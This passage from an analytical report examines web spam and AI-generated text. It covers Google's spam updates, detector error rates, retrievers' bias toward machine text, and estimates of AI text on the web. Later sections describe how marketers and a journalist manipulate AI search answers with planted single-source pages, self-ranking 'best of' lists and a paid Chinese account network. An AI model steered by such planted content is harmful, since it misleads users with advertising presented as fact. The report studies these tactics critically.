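| Style (27) | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| All (203) | 98.0 | 97.3 |

The structural score hardly changed after the rewording, but the comparison leaves out the word-level detectors. Madler relies on the earlier studies for evidence that those detectors are weak, so the table doesn't show that structural detection works better than word-level detection on reworded posts. The rewording also kept every claim and was done passage by passage, which would leave most of the argument's order intact. A publisher who also changed the structure might get a very different result.

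The structural classifier made 29 mistakes on the unedited test posts. It labeled nine machine-written posts as human and 20 of the 290 human posts, or 6.9%, as machine-written. At that rate, a search engine that finds 900,000 legitimate human-written pages a day would wrongly flag about 62,000 of them. Madler notes that the classifier ranks the posts almost perfectly, so a stricter threshold could probably prevent many of these errors. Cost is another obstacle, because scoring the features took 11 calls to a language model for every post.

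Madler lists several limits. The study covers posts that a model wrote in one go, not texts that people and models wrote together, and it did not test the many paraphrasing tools on the market. The human authors knew the business they were writing about, while the models had only a brief, so some of the differences may reflect the models' lack of information. All the human posts are older than the machine-written ones. Madler found that structure could not predict when a human post had appeared, which makes age a less likely explanation for the differences but doesn't rule it out. The companies are mostly American, and many are software firms. Madler also has a commercial interest as the operator of Sitefire, which sells a product for getting pages cited in AI-written answers.

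### Ranking systems that favour machine text

Some ranking systems may be promoting the machine-written text that detectors are built to find. Many use a neural retriever, a model that turns the query and each document into lists of numbers and ranks documents by how closely their numbers match the query's. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether such models rank human and machine text alike.

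Researchers had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages without changing the meaning. Human judges compared a sample of the pairs and found both versions equally relevant to the query in at least 98% of cases. When the researchers ran the queries on a mix of originals and rewrites, neural retrievers tended to rank the rewrites higher. The bias was stronger in re-rankers, the models that reorder the best results from a first search.

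Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced the result in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. With a retriever called ANCE, a relevant machine-written abstract came first for 24.7% of the queries and a relevant human-written one for 15.3%. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that word-matching systems, by contrast, have no general preference for either source and favour documents whose wording resembles the query's.

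Researchers disagree about why retrievers favor machine-written text. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) attribute it to low perplexity, which means that a language model finds the text easy to predict. They had a model rewrite documents with more or less randomness in its choice of words. The retriever ANCE gave the more predictable versions higher relevance scores, although the meaning was almost the same. They also estimated the effect of perplexity for six retrievers on three collections, and lower perplexity went with a higher score in 16 of the 18 estimates, 10 of which were statistically significant. But the method assumes that machine authorship affects the score only through perplexity. If something else about machine text, such as its choice of words, also raises the score, the method wrongly attributes that effect to perplexity.

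Xion and Nejdl found a different pattern when they tested retrievers before and after the usual training on MS MARCO, a large collection of queries with passages labelled as relevant. Before this training, the retrievers had no consistent preference between human and machine-written text. One of them, Contriever, put a relevant human abstract first for 27.7% of queries and a machine-written one first for 22.7%. After the training, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Perplexity, measured with the retrievers' own internal models, matched relevance hardly better than chance.

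*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on a larger scale. Five retrievers trained on relevance labels favoured machine text in all 14 collections tested, while eight other models gave mixed results. In MS MARCO, passages labelled as relevant tend to be more predictable and use slightly rarer words than the rest, and machine-written text differs from human text in the same two ways. A retriever can therefore learn to treat these traits as signs of relevance. The two traits explain little by themselves, since the correlation between perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) and a retriever's scores was never stronger than −0.033. But Huang and colleagues also found that the difference between how retrievers represent relevant and other passages resembles the difference between how they represent machine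 and human text. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik, 2026) likewise argues that labels reflect both how relevant documents are and which ones somebody selected for labelling.

If the bias comes from training, engineers can reduce it. Huang and colleagues did so by choosing training examples whose relevant and irrelevant passages were more alike in these traits. Removing the corresponding part of a trained retriever's numbers also helped.

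None of these experiments tested Google or Bing, whose rankings also depend on links and many other signals, so the size of the effect on the open web is unknown. The experiments also compared texts with the same meaning, whereas most spam contains less information than the pages it competes with. Still, a small preference matters when many similar pages compete for a few places. A filter can learn the same preference if people label its training examples by how polished they look, and language models used as judges also tend to overrate machine-written text.

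### Why authorship is the wrong target

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would make a poor spam filter, because many honest writers now use language models. Studies that Madler cites estimate that about 9% of new US newspaper articles and up to 24% of corporate press releases contain AI-generated text. Industry estimates for the web are much higher. According to one, about half of new English articles are written mainly by AI, and according to another, about three quarters of new pages involve some use of AI.

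Suppose a search engine finds 100,000 spam pages and 900,000 legitimate ones in a day, and that language models helped to write 90% of the spam and 40% of the rest. A perfect detector of machine-written text would flag 90,000 spam pages and 360,000 legitimate ones. Only 20% of the pages it flagged would be spam, and it would miss the 10,000 spam pages that people or templates had produced. Better detection of machine-written text can't fix these errors, because the detector in this example is already perfect.

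Watermarks have the same problem. Claude's mark cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, and a translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word. A small manufacturer that writes its product manual in Korean and has Claude translate it would publish a fully marked page, and a spammer using an open model would publish thousands of pages with no mark.

Penalising machine authorship would make this worse. Spammers would have a strong reason to learn how to disguise their text, and could then use the same methods on thousands of pages. Most honest writers wouldn't think to disguise theirs, so the filter would increasingly catch them instead.

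## After March 2024: repeated penalty updates and what still got through

Google still defines scaled content abuse much as it did in March 2024. It has mainly changed how often it updates its enforcement, and it publishes very little that would let outsiders judge the results.

### How enforcement works between policy changes

Google releases spam updates partly so that SpamBrain catches new types of spam. Glenn Gabe, the consultant who followed 1,000 of the sites removed in March 2024, compares these updates to patches. In *Google’s August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), an article for his consultancy, GSQi, he writes that Google can release one when it finds spammy sites ranking well. If he is right, each update is evidence that SpamBrain had been missing some spam.

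Google's reviewers can also impose manual actions at any time. Search Console now has a category for "major spam problems", and Rijo notes that its examples include scaled content abuse and cloaking.

Recovery from an automated demotion still takes months, whether the owner deletes the offending pages or adds an instruction that keeps them out of search engines. Gabe has seen sites recover this way, but an owner can't judge the odds from a few known recoveries. After an update against link spam, a clean-up may not help, because the site has permanently lost whatever benefit the bad links gave it.

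### The updates, in order

After March 2024, Google released spam updates in June and December of that year, then none for eight months. They became more frequent in 2026. The table below combines Google's public log of ranking updates with dates from two trade reports, *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion* (Rijo, 2026) and *Google November 2026 Broad Core Update Is Done Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026).

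| Update | Began | Took | Days since the last spam update began |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 spam update | 26 August 2025 | 27 days | 250 |
| December 2025 core update | 11 December 2025 | 18 days | |
| March 2026 spam update | 24 March 2026 | 19.5 hours | 210 |
| March 2026 core update | 27 March 2026 | 12 days | |
| May 2026 core update | 21 May 2026 | 12 days | |
| June 2026 spam update | 24 June 2026 | 2 days | 92 |
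| August 2026 spam update | 18 August 2026 | just under 3 days | 55 |
| September 2026 spam update | 24 September 2026 | 14 days | 37 |
| November 2026 core update | 10 November 2026 | 14 days | |

Shorter gaps between updates matter because a spam site can earn money until the filter can recognise it. The site in the earlier example costs $60 for a domain and a thousand generated pages, and each page that ranks earns $1 a month. If only 50 pages ranked, and the site opened just after one spam update and was caught by the next, it would earn about $345 over a 210-day gap but only about $61 over a 37-day gap, barely covering its cost. If all thousand pages ranked, it would still earn about $1,200 in 37 days. More frequent updates therefore hurt marginal spammers most and have much less effect on those whose pages rank well.

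Google hasn't explained the faster pace. It may have become better at building updates, or there may be more new spam to deal with. Gabe favours the second explanation and blames companies that publish at scale to appear in AI-written answers.

The September update took about 17 times as long as the one in March, although Google called it "a normal spam update". Rijo reports that Gary Illyes of Google showed a slide at an October talk that gave the usual length of a spam update as one to two days. *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026) lists three periods when site owners noticed large changes: 25 to 27 September, 30 September, and 4 to 6 October.

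Google described the November core update as a regular one, meant to bring up "relevant, satisfying content" from all types of sites. On the day the update finished, Google announced another core update for December. According to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Preannounces December 2026 Core Update*, Google had never announced an update in advance before.

### Why it is hard to tell what an update did

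Google did not say what share of queries the September 2026 update affected or what kinds of site it targeted, Rijo notes. Outsiders have had to rely on impressions and on commercial tools that track rankings. Early data from such tools suggested that the August 2025 update had muted effects, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Confirms August Spam Update Is Complete* (2025). Search Engine Land's *Google June 2026 spam update done rolling out* (2026) reports that the June update "felt a bit bigger" than the one in March.

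Closely spaced updates make this harder. The March 2026 core update began two days after the spam update finished, so a site that lost traffic that week could have been affected by either. The difference matters to the site's owner because only spam updates penalize violations.

The tracking tools have also become less dependable. *Twas The Core Before Core* (Gabe, 2026) reports that they gave very different results in November and that Gabe waited for Search Console data instead. Search Console is more reliable, but it shows owners only their own sites. A consultant with many clients can compare a few dozen sites, which is far from a representative sample of the web.

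Even perfect tracking would measure only changes in ranking. The charts could look the same whether an update demoted a thousand spam sites or five hundred spam sites and five hundred good ones, and somebody would have to read the pages to tell the difference.

### More manual actions in autumn 2026

Several consultants noticed more manual actions around the time of the September update. *Is Google Issuing More Google Search Manual Action Penalties?* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Marie Haynes, who has advised penalised sites for about two decades. She went from almost no requests for help with manual actions to several a week. The penalties were for thin content, pure spam and scaled content, and most of the sites belonged to "legitimate long standing businesses". Daniel Foley Carter also saw more manual actions, and blamed businesses that had replaced paid search specialists with cheap AI-written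 pages. He wrote that some sites lost over 90% of their traffic overnight.

The increase could be real, but a handful of consultants can't establish its size, and their clients aren't typical of the sites Google penalises. Someone who runs twenty disposable sites will abandon a penalised one and open another, while a plumbing company that has kept the same address for fifteen years will pay for help. Haynes would therefore see mostly established businesses even if nearly all the penalties went to disposable sites. Established businesses can also break the rule, for example by hiring an agency that fills their site with thousands of generated pages.

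### What Google tells its quality raters

In January 2025, Google expanded its instructions for quality raters from 170 to 181 pages, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* (2025). In a further edition, published on 11 September 2025, Google (2025) sets out two separate grounds for giving mass-produced content the lowest grade.

One rule covers whole sites made of worthless scaled content. Raters can apply it without proof if they "strongly suspect" scaled content abuse after looking at several pages.

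The other applies to a single page, even if the rest of the site is fine. The page gets the lowest grade if all or almost all of its main content is copied, reworded or generated with little to no effort, originality or added value. A page that shows some effort or originality, but not much, gets a "low" grade instead. Using generative AI doesn't by itself determine the grade, and Google mentions that people can put a lot of effort into artwork made with it.

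This avoids having to detect machine-written text, but raters still have to recognise worthless content. To find copied text, Google tells them to search for a sentence from the page and see whether an older page has the same words. This won't find text that a language model has reworded. For that, raters should look for pages that contain only common knowledge, overlap heavily with sources such as Wikipedia, or include leftover phrases such as "As an AI language model".

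One of Google's examples is an article about the praying mantis that drifts into "praying mollies" and "praying mollusks". A current language model would rarely make that mistake, and deleting a leftover phrase takes seconds. A fluent, accurate page that adds nothing to the ten pages it came from is harder to grade properly, because the rater has to know something about the subject or read the other ten.

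The "strongly suspect" standard also affects how Google tests its filters. Raters might mistake a legitimate directory of bus times for scaled spam because its pages all look alike. If a filter makes the same mistake, its decision will be scored as correct because it matches the raters' grades. Google could catch such errors by having someone with more time, or more knowledge of the subject, check a sample of the grades.

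### Penalties that reach into advertising

Two of Google's rules extend its search policies to its advertising business. One, a rule for publishers, lets Google switch off its ads on pages that violate the spam policies. This matters because many mass-produced pages make money mainly from ads.

The other applies to sites that buy ads. Google's *Abusing the ad network* forbids advertisers from breaking the search spam policies. Since December 2024, Google has also rejected ads that lead to pages or sites it has removed from search through a manual action, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Policy Disapproves Ads Pointing To Sites With Manual Actions* (2024). Google gives at least seven days' warning before suspending the advertiser's account. One manual action can therefore end a site's search traffic, its income from Google's ads and its ability to buy visitors from Google.

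This makes a correct decision more effective, because it targets the spammer's reward as well as the ranking. It also increases the harm from a wrong decision, because an honest site that loses its search traffic would normally try to replace it with advertising, and the largest seller of search ads refuses its ads.

Google also has a conflict of interest. It takes a share of the income from ads on other people's pages, so it earns money from a spam page that carries its ads and loses that money when it enforces its own rule. A second, less obvious conflict is that a business Google demotes by mistake may start paying Google for visitors it used to get free. The rule on manual actions limits this for removed sites, but it doesn't cover a site that an automated demotion has moved to the third page of results.

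Google says taking part in its advertising programmes doesn't affect a site's ranking. It has good reason to keep to this, since it earns much more from ads beside its own search results than from ads on other sites, and that income depends on people finding the results useful. The March 2024 removals also cost it some income, because many of the removed sites carried ads. But a conflict of interest can influence smaller decisions, such as how many engineers to assign to spam or how sure to be before removing a profitable class of pages. Outsiders can't check those decisions, and Google also produces nearly all the figures on how well the filter works.

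### Four sites that fell in August 2026

Gabe gave the most detailed public account of what one of these updates hit, describing four unnamed sites that fell in August 2026.

| Site | What Gabe found | Reported size or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A site on a sensitive topic where bad advice can do serious harm | Pages for many countries built from templates, with passages of AI-generated text | Lost its rankings for over 200,000 queries |
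| 2. A shopping site | Categories and products filled in automatically from Amazon, with affiliate links and AI-generated text at the bottom | Lost its rankings for over 14,000 queries |
| 3. A site with product information | Templates with facts available elsewhere, aggressive ads, and some genuine contributions from users | 1.5 million pages in Google's index, about 85% of them from templates |
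| 4. A site in what Gabe calls a risky niche | Pages for popular queries that often lacked what people wanted and sent them on to a riskier site | Over 250,000 pages; fell or vanished for nearly 25,000 queries |

All four sites were fairly crude. The second resembles sites that Gabe remembers Panda demoting between 2011 and 2014, and the fourth combined mass-produced pages with deceptive links. Yet all four ranked for many queries until August, even though SpamBrain was running throughout and Google had released another spam update in June. This is good evidence that large sites of this kind were still getting through in the summer of 2026.

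Gabe's four examples are much weaker evidence about what the update targeted. He found some of the sites because their rankings had fallen, and heard about others from companies that had been hit. He didn't compare them with similar sites that kept their rankings. He could have found the same four whether the update demoted 4% or 90% of all sites that combine templates with generated text.

The AI detector scores don't help much either. The text on the second site typically scored 97% or more, and a detector may well be right about unedited text like this. But Google's rule doesn't depend on whether a machine wrote the text, and many pages that kept their rankings would probably score just as high. Gabe's consultancy also sells help with recovering from updates. The cases may still be true, but he has a commercial reason to present the falls as explainable and the damage as fixable, and nobody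 else can check because the sites are anonymous.

Part of the third site seems to have been worth keeping. Gabe thought its user contributions looked legitimate, and about 15% of its indexed pages, or 225,000, lay outside the templated part. But its rankings fell in every section, so any useful pages fell with the rest, as one would expect when a filter rates a site as a whole.

A better test would start before an update. A researcher could draw a random sample of sites, record how each one makes its pages, have people grade their usefulness, and then see which ones fall in search results after the update. Comparing a few hundred useful sites with a few hundred useless ones that use the same templates would show whether the update hit the useless ones more often.

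### How much of the web is now machine-written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of how much generated text the web contains. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages, each with at least 500 characters of text, from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web. The pages came from 71 of its snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026.

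Simply counting the pages that a detector flags gives the wrong answer, because the detector misses some machine-written pages and flags some human ones. If both error rates are known, the basic correction is

true share = (F − f) / (s − f)

where F is the share of all pages that the detector flags, f is the share of human-written pages that it flags by mistake, and s is the share of machine-written pages that it catches. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If it flags 26% of the web, the true share is 0.21/0.85, or about 25%. If it flags 5%, the true share is zero.

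Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this idea, with two detectors for English and one for other languages. They estimated f mostly from pages archived before 2022, when hardly anyone published text from language models, and s from collections of text of known origin. In their model, the error rates can differ between languages and kinds of site, and can change over time, which matters if people have begun to write more like chatbots.

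By one estimate, about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All pages | 24% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |
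| Sites with the highest PageRank (top 0.001%) | 11.6% |
| Sites with the lowest PageRank (bottom 90%) | 27.5% |

This is lower than the industry estimate that about half of new English articles are mainly AI-written. The two figures are compatible because that estimate covers new articles, while Visokay and colleagues counted every page in the archive, including pages unchanged for years. They also note that Graphite, a marketing firm, found that the AI share of new English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. The AI share of all pages can keep rising long after the share of new ones levels off, as new pages accumulate.

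AI use is similarly uneven among newspapers. In a study of 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, the articles with detectable AI use came mostly from small local papers.

### Pages published and pages seen

A page that nobody opens does little harm, so AI text's share of the pages people see matters more than its share of all published pages. PageRank offers a rough way to estimate this, because a site's score is roughly the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend there. Over the whole period, the most central group of sites held about 4% of the pages but 30% of the total PageRank. If we weight each group by its PageRank, and assume that the groups in the middle fall between their neighbours, 16% to 21% of the pages that this random reader sees contain AI text, somewhat less than the 24% of published pages that do.

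Real readers follow search results rather than clicking links at random, and a search engine can send a million people to a page with hardly any links to it. Google Discover, a feed that suggests articles to people who haven't searched for anything, can do the same. PageRank is a poor guide to what people see in Discover. Google sometimes updates Discover's ranking separately, most recently in an update that began on 5 February 2026 and took almost 22 days.

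To measure ordinary search results, a researcher would need a representative set of real queries, the pages Google returns for them and the number of clicks each page gets. Google has all of this data. Google claims that over 99% of visits from Search are free of spam. Visits are the right unit, but the figure depends on Google's own judgement of what counts as spam.

The lower AI share on central sites also doesn't show that Google's filter works. Common Crawl doesn't use Google's rankings, and the central group includes the Internet Archive, Harvard and the European Union, which have their own reasons to write differently from a small shop. Visokay and colleagues also found that differences in language, length and type of address could not explain the gap.

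The 24% would also include legitimate pages, such as that of a hair salon that used a chatbot to tidy up its opening hours, so it is not the share of the web that is spam. But the filter's task has changed considerably since 2022, when fluent text that a language model helped to produce was almost absent from the web. Such text is now on about one page in four. AI search tools cite it too, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) classed 27.8% of the sources cited by Microsoft's Copilot as AI-generated.

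### Asking users instead

Kagi, a small search engine that people pay to use, relies on its users to report AI-made sites. Google also accepts reports, and its *Search Quality User report* has a category for scaled content abuse. But Google said in 2020 that it would use spam reports to improve its automated detection, not to punish individual sites. Kagi uses reports more directly to decide which sites to act on.

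User reports have an advantage over all of Google's published figures because they come from people who wanted something from the page and can tell whether they got it. They also concentrate on pages that people see, so nobody wastes time on the millions of pages that never appear in a result. And Kagi earns its money from subscriptions, so it doesn't lose advertising income when it demotes a site.

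User reports are likely to miss many pages. If a site has a hundred thousand pages on obscure topics, each page might get only one or two readers a year, and most readers won't file a report. Spreading the pages over twenty sites makes each site even harder to notice. Users can also be wrong about who wrote a page, and a business could report its competitors. Requiring a paid account makes false reports more expensive, but this would deter them less if Kagi grew large enough for a ranking there to be worth much more than a subscription.

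## 2024 to 2026: manipulation of AI answers in search

Since 2024 Google has often answered queries with an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model and shown above the ordinary results. It later added AI Mode, a more extensive version. Spammers can now try to influence what the answer says as well as where a page ranks.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found AI Overviews on 51.5% of 5,000 real queries in December 2025. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found them on 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. Half of the trending queries were about sports, and 41% had two words, a length that rarely triggers an AI Overview. AI Overviews appeared on 64.7% of the trending queries phrased as questions.

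### From a query to a written answer

In its guide for site owners, Google describes how its systems build an answer:

1. A language model turns the query into several related ones, a step called query fan-out. For "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals".
2. Google's ordinary ranking systems retrieve matching pages from the search index.
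3. The system picks out the relevant information from those pages.
4. The model writes an answer, with links to pages that support it.

The sources cited in AI answers differ a lot from the ordinary search results. Grossman and colleagues compared the two lists for 7,439 queries, and the typical overlap works out to about three of nine addresses. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews appeared nowhere on the first page of results. Their overlap looks larger than Grossman's because they compared whole domains and counted about 32 links per results page, including many to social media. Fan-out probably explains much of the difference between the cited sources and the ordinary results, since a page can rank well for one of the related queries and badly for the original.

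### What a spammer needs now

Much ordinary web spam earns money only when somebody clicks, and AI answers reduce clicks. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Thin pages covered in advertisements are therefore worth less than they were. But a company with something to sell gains whenever an AI answer recommends its product, even if nobody opens the page behind the recommendation. Marketers call the work of getting into these answers generative engine optimization (GEO). GEO includes both ordinary marketing and deception. Google can't deter the deceptive kind by withholding advertising income, because promotional pages don't depend on it.

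A spam page doesn't have to rank first to affect an AI answer. It only has to be among the sources, and the median AI Overview cites eight. Suppose that 1% of the pages an engine retrieves are spam, and that each answer uses eight pages chosen independently. About 8% of answers (1 − 0.99⁸) would then use at least one spam page, even though the filter is no worse than before. Users can skip a spam page in a list of links, but a summary mixes its content with that of the other sources.

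Popularity also seems to matter less in AI answers than in ordinary search results. In the study by Grossman and colleagues, the top ordinary result came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries. The figure was 40.0% for the first source in an AI Overview and 32.6% for the first source in an answer from Gemini, Google's chatbot model. Obscure sites are not necessarily bad, and the researchers found no significant tendency to cite sites with security threats. But a new site can get cited more easily if it doesn't need years of accumulated reputation.

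A spammer can avoid even that by publishing on a platform the engine already uses. Social networks, video sites and forums, where most posts appear without an editor's review, supplied 14.2% of the links in the AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected.

AI answers are also less stable than ordinary results. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice, the two lists of AI Overview sources had a similarity of 0.66, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.78 for ordinary results. Small edits such as changing "what is" to "what's" lowered the similarity further. Someone investigating a user's report of a planted claim may therefore get a different answer from the one the user saw.

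### Questions that only one page answers

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily he could manipulate AI answers. He spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited a championship he had invented. Within a day Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), though Anthropic's Claude was not.

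Germain chose a question that nobody else had written about, so the engines had no better page to retrieve. Obituary spam exploited the same weakness in ordinary search. Germain's test shows that one page can be enough to manipulate an answer, but it is weak evidence about questions such as which mattress to buy, where thousands of pages compete.

Real events can create the same gap for a few hours. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua took place, Grossman and colleagues asked Google who had won. The AI Overview named Paul as the winner and cited several sources. Only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, contained that claim.

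### Lists that put their own publisher first

To influence AI answers to commercial questions, companies commonly publish "best of" lists that rank the products in their category and put their own first. Lily Ray, the consultant who had complained about Google's results in 2024, called the tactic "remarkably simple". By May 2025, search specialists had noticed that AI Overviews cited such lists as if they were independent, according to PPC Land (2026).

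Publishing a list that ranks one's own brand first may have become less effective. In *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, Rijo (2026) reports that 83% of the AI answers that used such a page left out the brand that had ranked itself first. The publisher may therefore be giving the search engine free research about its competitors.

Adjusting the text of a page seems to achieve little too. Early GEO experiments on 2023 engines found that adding quotations, statistics or references made pages more visible in AI answers. *Scoring Without the Engine* (Bajemon and Rochet, 2026) tested these three edits on ten current families of engines and found that none changed how often the engines cited a page. A score based only on a page's text also poorly predicted which of several pages an engine would cite, with a correlation of 0.11. Models that also considered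 the query reached about 0.4. Both researchers work for a GEO company, so they have a commercial interest in how people measure GEO.

### A paid network on Chinese platforms

The best evidence about large-scale GEO comes from China. For *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented a company and paid a GEO vendor to publish two articles promoting it, which revealed two of the vendor's accounts. The researchers used the names of other clients in those accounts' articles to find more accounts promoting the same clients, and kept the ones that seemed to be working together. This left 3,755 accounts on Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai, three platforms that publish users' articles.

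They analysed 1,985 of the accounts and counted 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion. Much of that count depends on labels assigned by software, because only 11% of the articles named an identified client in the title. A person checked 153 of these labels and agreed with 89% of them.

These accounts have very few followers (the median on Bilibili is nine), so the network needs search engines and AI assistants to find its articles. It mostly promotes ordinary products, such as skin cream and liver tablets. On its main Bilibili accounts, recommendation lists and similar articles grew from 16% of the promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025.

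In October 2026 the researchers asked nine AI assistants for recommendations in nine categories that the network targets, then checked whether the cited pages came from the network. Their strictest count includes only pages by a known network account. The second count adds probable copies on other sites, and the broadest adds every page that names the client, including genuine news coverage.

| Assistant | Known network accounts | With probable copies | Every page naming the client |
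|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| All nine assistants | 4.5% | 7.2% | 20% |

Wenxin stands out because it takes 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, which Baidu also owns. The columns differ widely for the American assistants, so it is very uncertain how much they rely on the network. The researchers also chose questions that the network targets, so its share of citations across all questions is probably much lower.

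A second test covered 14 other clients and eight assistants. The answers named the client 52% of the time and a leading brand in the same category 68% of the time. A rate of 52% is high for little-known brands, but some of the clients also had genuine coverage, and nobody knows how often the assistants would have named them without the paid articles. Clients with more articles were not named more often. Tang and colleagues therefore describe their results as associations, not effects.

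Invented products provide clearer evidence that manipulation changes AI answers, because all the coverage of them is fake. In March 2026 a Chinese consumer-rights programme showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fake product as the best in its category within days.

The assistants didn't always repeat paid claims as fact. Paid articles for one client, a bicycle brand, called it the "king" of a supposedly traditional ranking of makers. Wenxin repeated this in two of three runs. Google's AI Overview gave the title to an established rival and attributed the client's claim to commercial promotion. When the researchers asked about a stock-advisory firm that a regulator had penalised, 19 of 25 answers mentioned the penalty. But when they asked which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers recommended at least one that advertises through the network.

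### Answers that match their sources

Xu and colleagues checked 7,491 AI Overviews against the pages they cited. A language model split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and looked for each one in the cited pages. It judged that the pages supported 89.0% of the claims, did not mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other about 1.4%. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

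The estimate that 11% of claims lack proper support is probably too high. The researchers didn't collect the text of social media posts and videos. If those supported every doubtful claim they could have supported, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed before the researchers could check them.

But this test measures whether an answer matches its sources, so a planted claim passes easily. Germain's hot-dog title would count as fully supported because his own page supports it. A system with an error rate of zero on this test could still repeat advertisements.

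Source quality therefore needs a separate check. Xu and colleagues used a credibility score from 0 to 1 that combines several ratings of news sites. The sources in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all links on the first page of results, but half of those first-page links led to social media and similar platforms. In a separate comparison with only the top ordinary result, the AI Overview's sources scored lower, at 0.740 against 0.777.

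These averages are weak evidence about GEO. About 40% of the cited pages had no score, and many of those were on social platforms or companies' own sites, where much promotional content appears. Only 23 of the AI Overviews answered shopping queries.

### How far the existing filter reaches

On 15 May 2026 Google rewrote the opening of its spam policies. The old text defined spam as deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems into ranking content highly. Schwartz reports in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* that the new text adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google said it wanted to make clear that the policies apply to all of Search. PPC Land points out that the change introduced no new rules.

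Google's guide, published at the same time, applies the rule on scaled content abuse to query fan-out. A site breaks the rule if it makes a separate page for every related query mainly to manipulate rankings or AI answers. The guide is vaguer about fake "mentions" of a brand on other people's sites, saying only that seeking them "isn't as helpful as it might seem".

A page can appear in Google's AI Overviews or AI Mode only if it is in the index and could appear in ordinary results with a snippet. If a manual action removes a site from Search, the site must therefore disappear from these AI answers too.

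Demotion is less reliable, because an answer may draw on results for several queries. Suppose a demoted page has a 2% chance of being retrieved for each query. If the model sends ten related queries and the chances are independent, the page has an 18% chance of being retrieved at least once. Google may apply further checks before it uses a page. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google published a document in November 2026 on how it selects links for AI Overviews.

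The filter is weakest against articles on large platforms. Much of Google's enforcement applies to whole sites, and Google can't demote a video platform with millions of honest users just because a few thousand accounts sell promotion. A paid article on a respected platform also benefits when Google judges new pages by their domain. Google's site reputation policy bars outsiders from exploiting a respected site's ranking, but it exempts sites designed for users' own content. The articles could still count as scaled content abuse, but somebody would first have to discover that hundreds of accounts belong to one operation.

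Recognising the articles by their format doesn't work for long. The Chinese broadcast used ranked lists as its example, and afterwards their share of the network's promotional articles on Bilibili fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. Other formats replaced them, such as articles titled with a buyer's question. The number of accounts publishing promotional articles each month did not fall.

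The model that writes the answer can act as a second filter by ignoring pages that look unreliable. This may be why so many self-promotional lists failed to get their publishers named. The conflict of interest is obvious when the site and the winner share a name, but paid articles under somebody else's account hide it. In the Chinese study, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page did, and 15% of the time otherwise. The two sets of figures cover different engines and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

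Google seems to be enforcing the rule slowly. Rijo reports that citations of self-ranking lists in AI Overviews fell by 38%, and some reports said the August 2026 spam update focused on mass-produced AI text. Schwartz (2026) reports in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* that Mueller was still telling site owners in October 2026 that Google's systems would eventually catch up with such tactics. Google's decisions also apply only to Google, so other companies that build answers from the web have to find the same spam themselves or rely on a search engine that has found it.

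### Generated sources for generated answers

Language models wrote some of the pages behind AI answers. *Synthetic Sources?* put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected 26,266 different sources. It extracted text from 19,154 of these, and a commercial detector classed 3,056 of them (about 16%) as AI-generated.

| Engine | Share of cited sources classed as AI-generated |
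|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true share is probably higher. The detector made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from news sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same proportion here, the share would be about 23%.

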